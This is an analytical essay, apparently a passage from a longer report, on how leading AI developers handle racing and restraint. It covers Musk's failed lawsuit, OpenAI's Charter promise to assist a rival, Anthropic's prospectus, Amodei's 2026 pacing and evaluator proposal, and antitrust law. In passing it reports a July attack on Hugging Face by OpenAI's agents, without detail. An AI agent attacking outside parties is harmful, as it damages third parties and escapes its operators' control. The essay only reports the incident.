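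Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He owned a competitor by then, so the lawsuit could have been an attack on a rival as well as a grievance. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that jurors in Oakland rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, because he had filed too late. According to *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (Ars Technica, 2026), they found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, and the law gave him three years to sue. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the case. Musk promised to appeal.

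The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI's founders broke their promises to Musk or misused his donations, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. The verdict is therefore not evidence of the founders' motives, and the emails remain a better source.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a Charter promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

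This is a promise to bandwagon for the sake of safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If the runner-up drops out, the leader can slow down and test its work. The runner-up could help even more by also lending the leader its researchers and chips.

The promise has two weaknesses. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough, and no outsider can measure whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI. OpenAI would also lose much less by breaking the promise than by keeping it. When it published the Charter, it was a nonprofit without a commercial product. By late 2026 it was a very large business, and its suppliers would still expect payment if it stopped competing.

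OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, though its directors aren't known to have invoked the Charter. After dismissing Altman, they approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. Sutskever, then a director, later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had been unhappy with the idea and that other directors were more supportive. The talks failed, and Altman returned within days.

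The promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside still stands on paper. OpenAI kept the Charter when it restructured in October 2025, and the clause was still on its website in June 2026. Altman didn't repeat the promise in the new principles he published in April 2026, which suggests that OpenAI's managers don't expect to act on it. But the omission doesn't cancel the promise, so Euronews (2026) went too far when it reported, based on the new principles, that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

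OpenAI's nonprofit parent might in theory insist that the company help a rival. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the restructuring, reports that the company must consider only its mission when making safety decisions, and that the nonprofit oversees them. The nonprofit can also remove the company's directors. Even so, a rival would be unwise to slow down in the hope of getting OpenAI's help.

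### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints," as quoted by Yeni Şafak. The company also says that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

That same method may be hard to control. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." In effect, Anthropic tells investors that it must pursue a kind of progress it may not be able to make safe. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu calls this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences."

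Anthropic also warns that an accident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and strict regulation on all of them. This gives it a selfish reason to care how safely OpenAI works. Models of AI races also include a hazard that all developers share, but the shared damage Anthropic describes is political.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders also control most ordinary votes. The company therefore has more legal freedom to slow down than most, so shareholders' interests can't fully explain why it races. Its stated reason for not slowing down on its own is that rivals would continue.

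Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead." In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). As Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus, the company offers to admit outside evaluators unilaterally but says slower development would have to be industry-wide.

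The company has therefore told journalists, the public and investors much the same thing, which makes it more likely to be sincere. Dropping the pause promise is stronger evidence, because it embarrassed a developer that attracts staff and customers through its reputation for safety. But a promise to slow down if others do requires nothing of a developer until the others agree, so both a developer that wanted to race and one that sincerely wanted to stop could make it.

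### The offers of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, six weeks before the prospectus appeared, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier." He argued that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could follow, and he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, from a US law firm, stresses that he proposed slower development and not a halt. His plan had three steps:

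1. Each developer would bring in independent evaluators, with access much like an employee's.
2. The leading companies would coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments would cooperate on the same problem worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it, while Musk and Hassabis backed the general idea. Rivals usually match each other's escalation, but here one company accepted a burden and a competitor promised to accept it too. The timing and Altman's stated reason both fit this account, since he was plainly responding to Amodei. However, OpenAI also needed to restore trust after the Hugging Face attack and might have invited evaluators anyway.

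Some trailing companies saw the leaders' restraint as an aggressive move. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer of open models that is backed by the United Arab Emirates. He said his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic and feared that a freeze would give the market to whoever had the best model. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most computing power and customers.

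Whether they are right depends on who has to slow down. If the leaders work at half speed for a year while Bellamy's institute keeps its old speed, the institute makes a year's progress to their six months' and catches up. If everyone works at half speed, the institute stays just as far behind and needs a year to reach where the leaders are now. Amodei's proposal is about the most capable models, which might leave followers some room to catch up, though a fixed limit on the leaders would leave followers more.

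Chinese developers had a clearer reason to object, because Amodei also wrote that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced." American rivals can show restraint toward one another while still escalating against everyone else, and outsiders will judge the offer by how it treats them.

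### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Anthropic has gone furthest. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture would therefore have a lot to lose by writing a damning report. The article also says that other evaluators have published an open letter opposing such ties.

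A later arrangement is more convincing. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't block them, though it may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public that it has removed something and whether it agrees with the reason.

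OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it said it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had just fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees fear being fired for talking to them.

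The delay matters because inspection supports mutual restraint only if both developers are inspected. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that outside evaluators could help developers slow down by showing each that the other isn't racing in secret. OpenAI might get some idea of what Anthropic is doing from METR's reports, but Anthropic would learn nothing similar about OpenAI until OpenAI's assessors had started work and were free to publish.

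Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised only to work with outside auditors or evaluators, in September's voluntary White House accord. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. An evaluator could therefore do everything Amodei asked and still miss a problem that appears only in those settings.

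There is little sign of the second step. The leading developers haven't announced a common limit on pace, and they kept releasing large models that autumn. A release mostly reflects work done months earlier, so those releases don't show how fast the companies were training new models at the time. OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, but that was before Amodei's essay and followed a failure of its own systems.

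### What antitrust law lets rivals agree

Amodei knew that an agreement on pace could be illegal. In his essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026) call Amodei's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and David Sacks described it as a pretext for a cartel.

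The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to produce less, and a joint limit on new models could look like that. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Competitors generally can't decide for themselves that competition in their field is too dangerous, though Congress can.

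A joint safety project that happens to slow its members is more likely to survive antitrust law than an agreement simply to slow down. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output. He also thinks the law would protect them as restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is more doubtful and thinks the developers have hurt their own case by the way they presented it. He says they should have emphasized joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect. For example, they could develop a common test for dangerous hacking and each hold back any model that fails it.

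Federal law partly protects joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms, and it limits damages if the members notify the government. It generally doesn't cover agreements to stop members' other research, such as a pact on the pace of AI development. Companies that cooperate on safety can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on cleaner exhausts and then agreeing not to exceed the legal minimum.

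Each company may still slow down on its own, tell the public why, and admit evaluators. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The risk grows when one company makes its restraint depend on a competitor's and the competitor accepts.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, alleging that the companies had agreed to a slowdown that would make their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Supporting the same idea on the same day isn't necessarily an agreement, and the plaintiffs will have trouble showing harm if the companies never slowed down. But the September statements are somewhat better evidence of motive than most public essays, because the lawsuit shows that the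 executives took a legal risk by making them.

OpenAI's Charter could conflict with the same law. If OpenAI stopped competing with Anthropic and started assisting it, two of the largest sellers of AI models would have agreed not to compete. OpenAI might need the government's permission to keep its promise.
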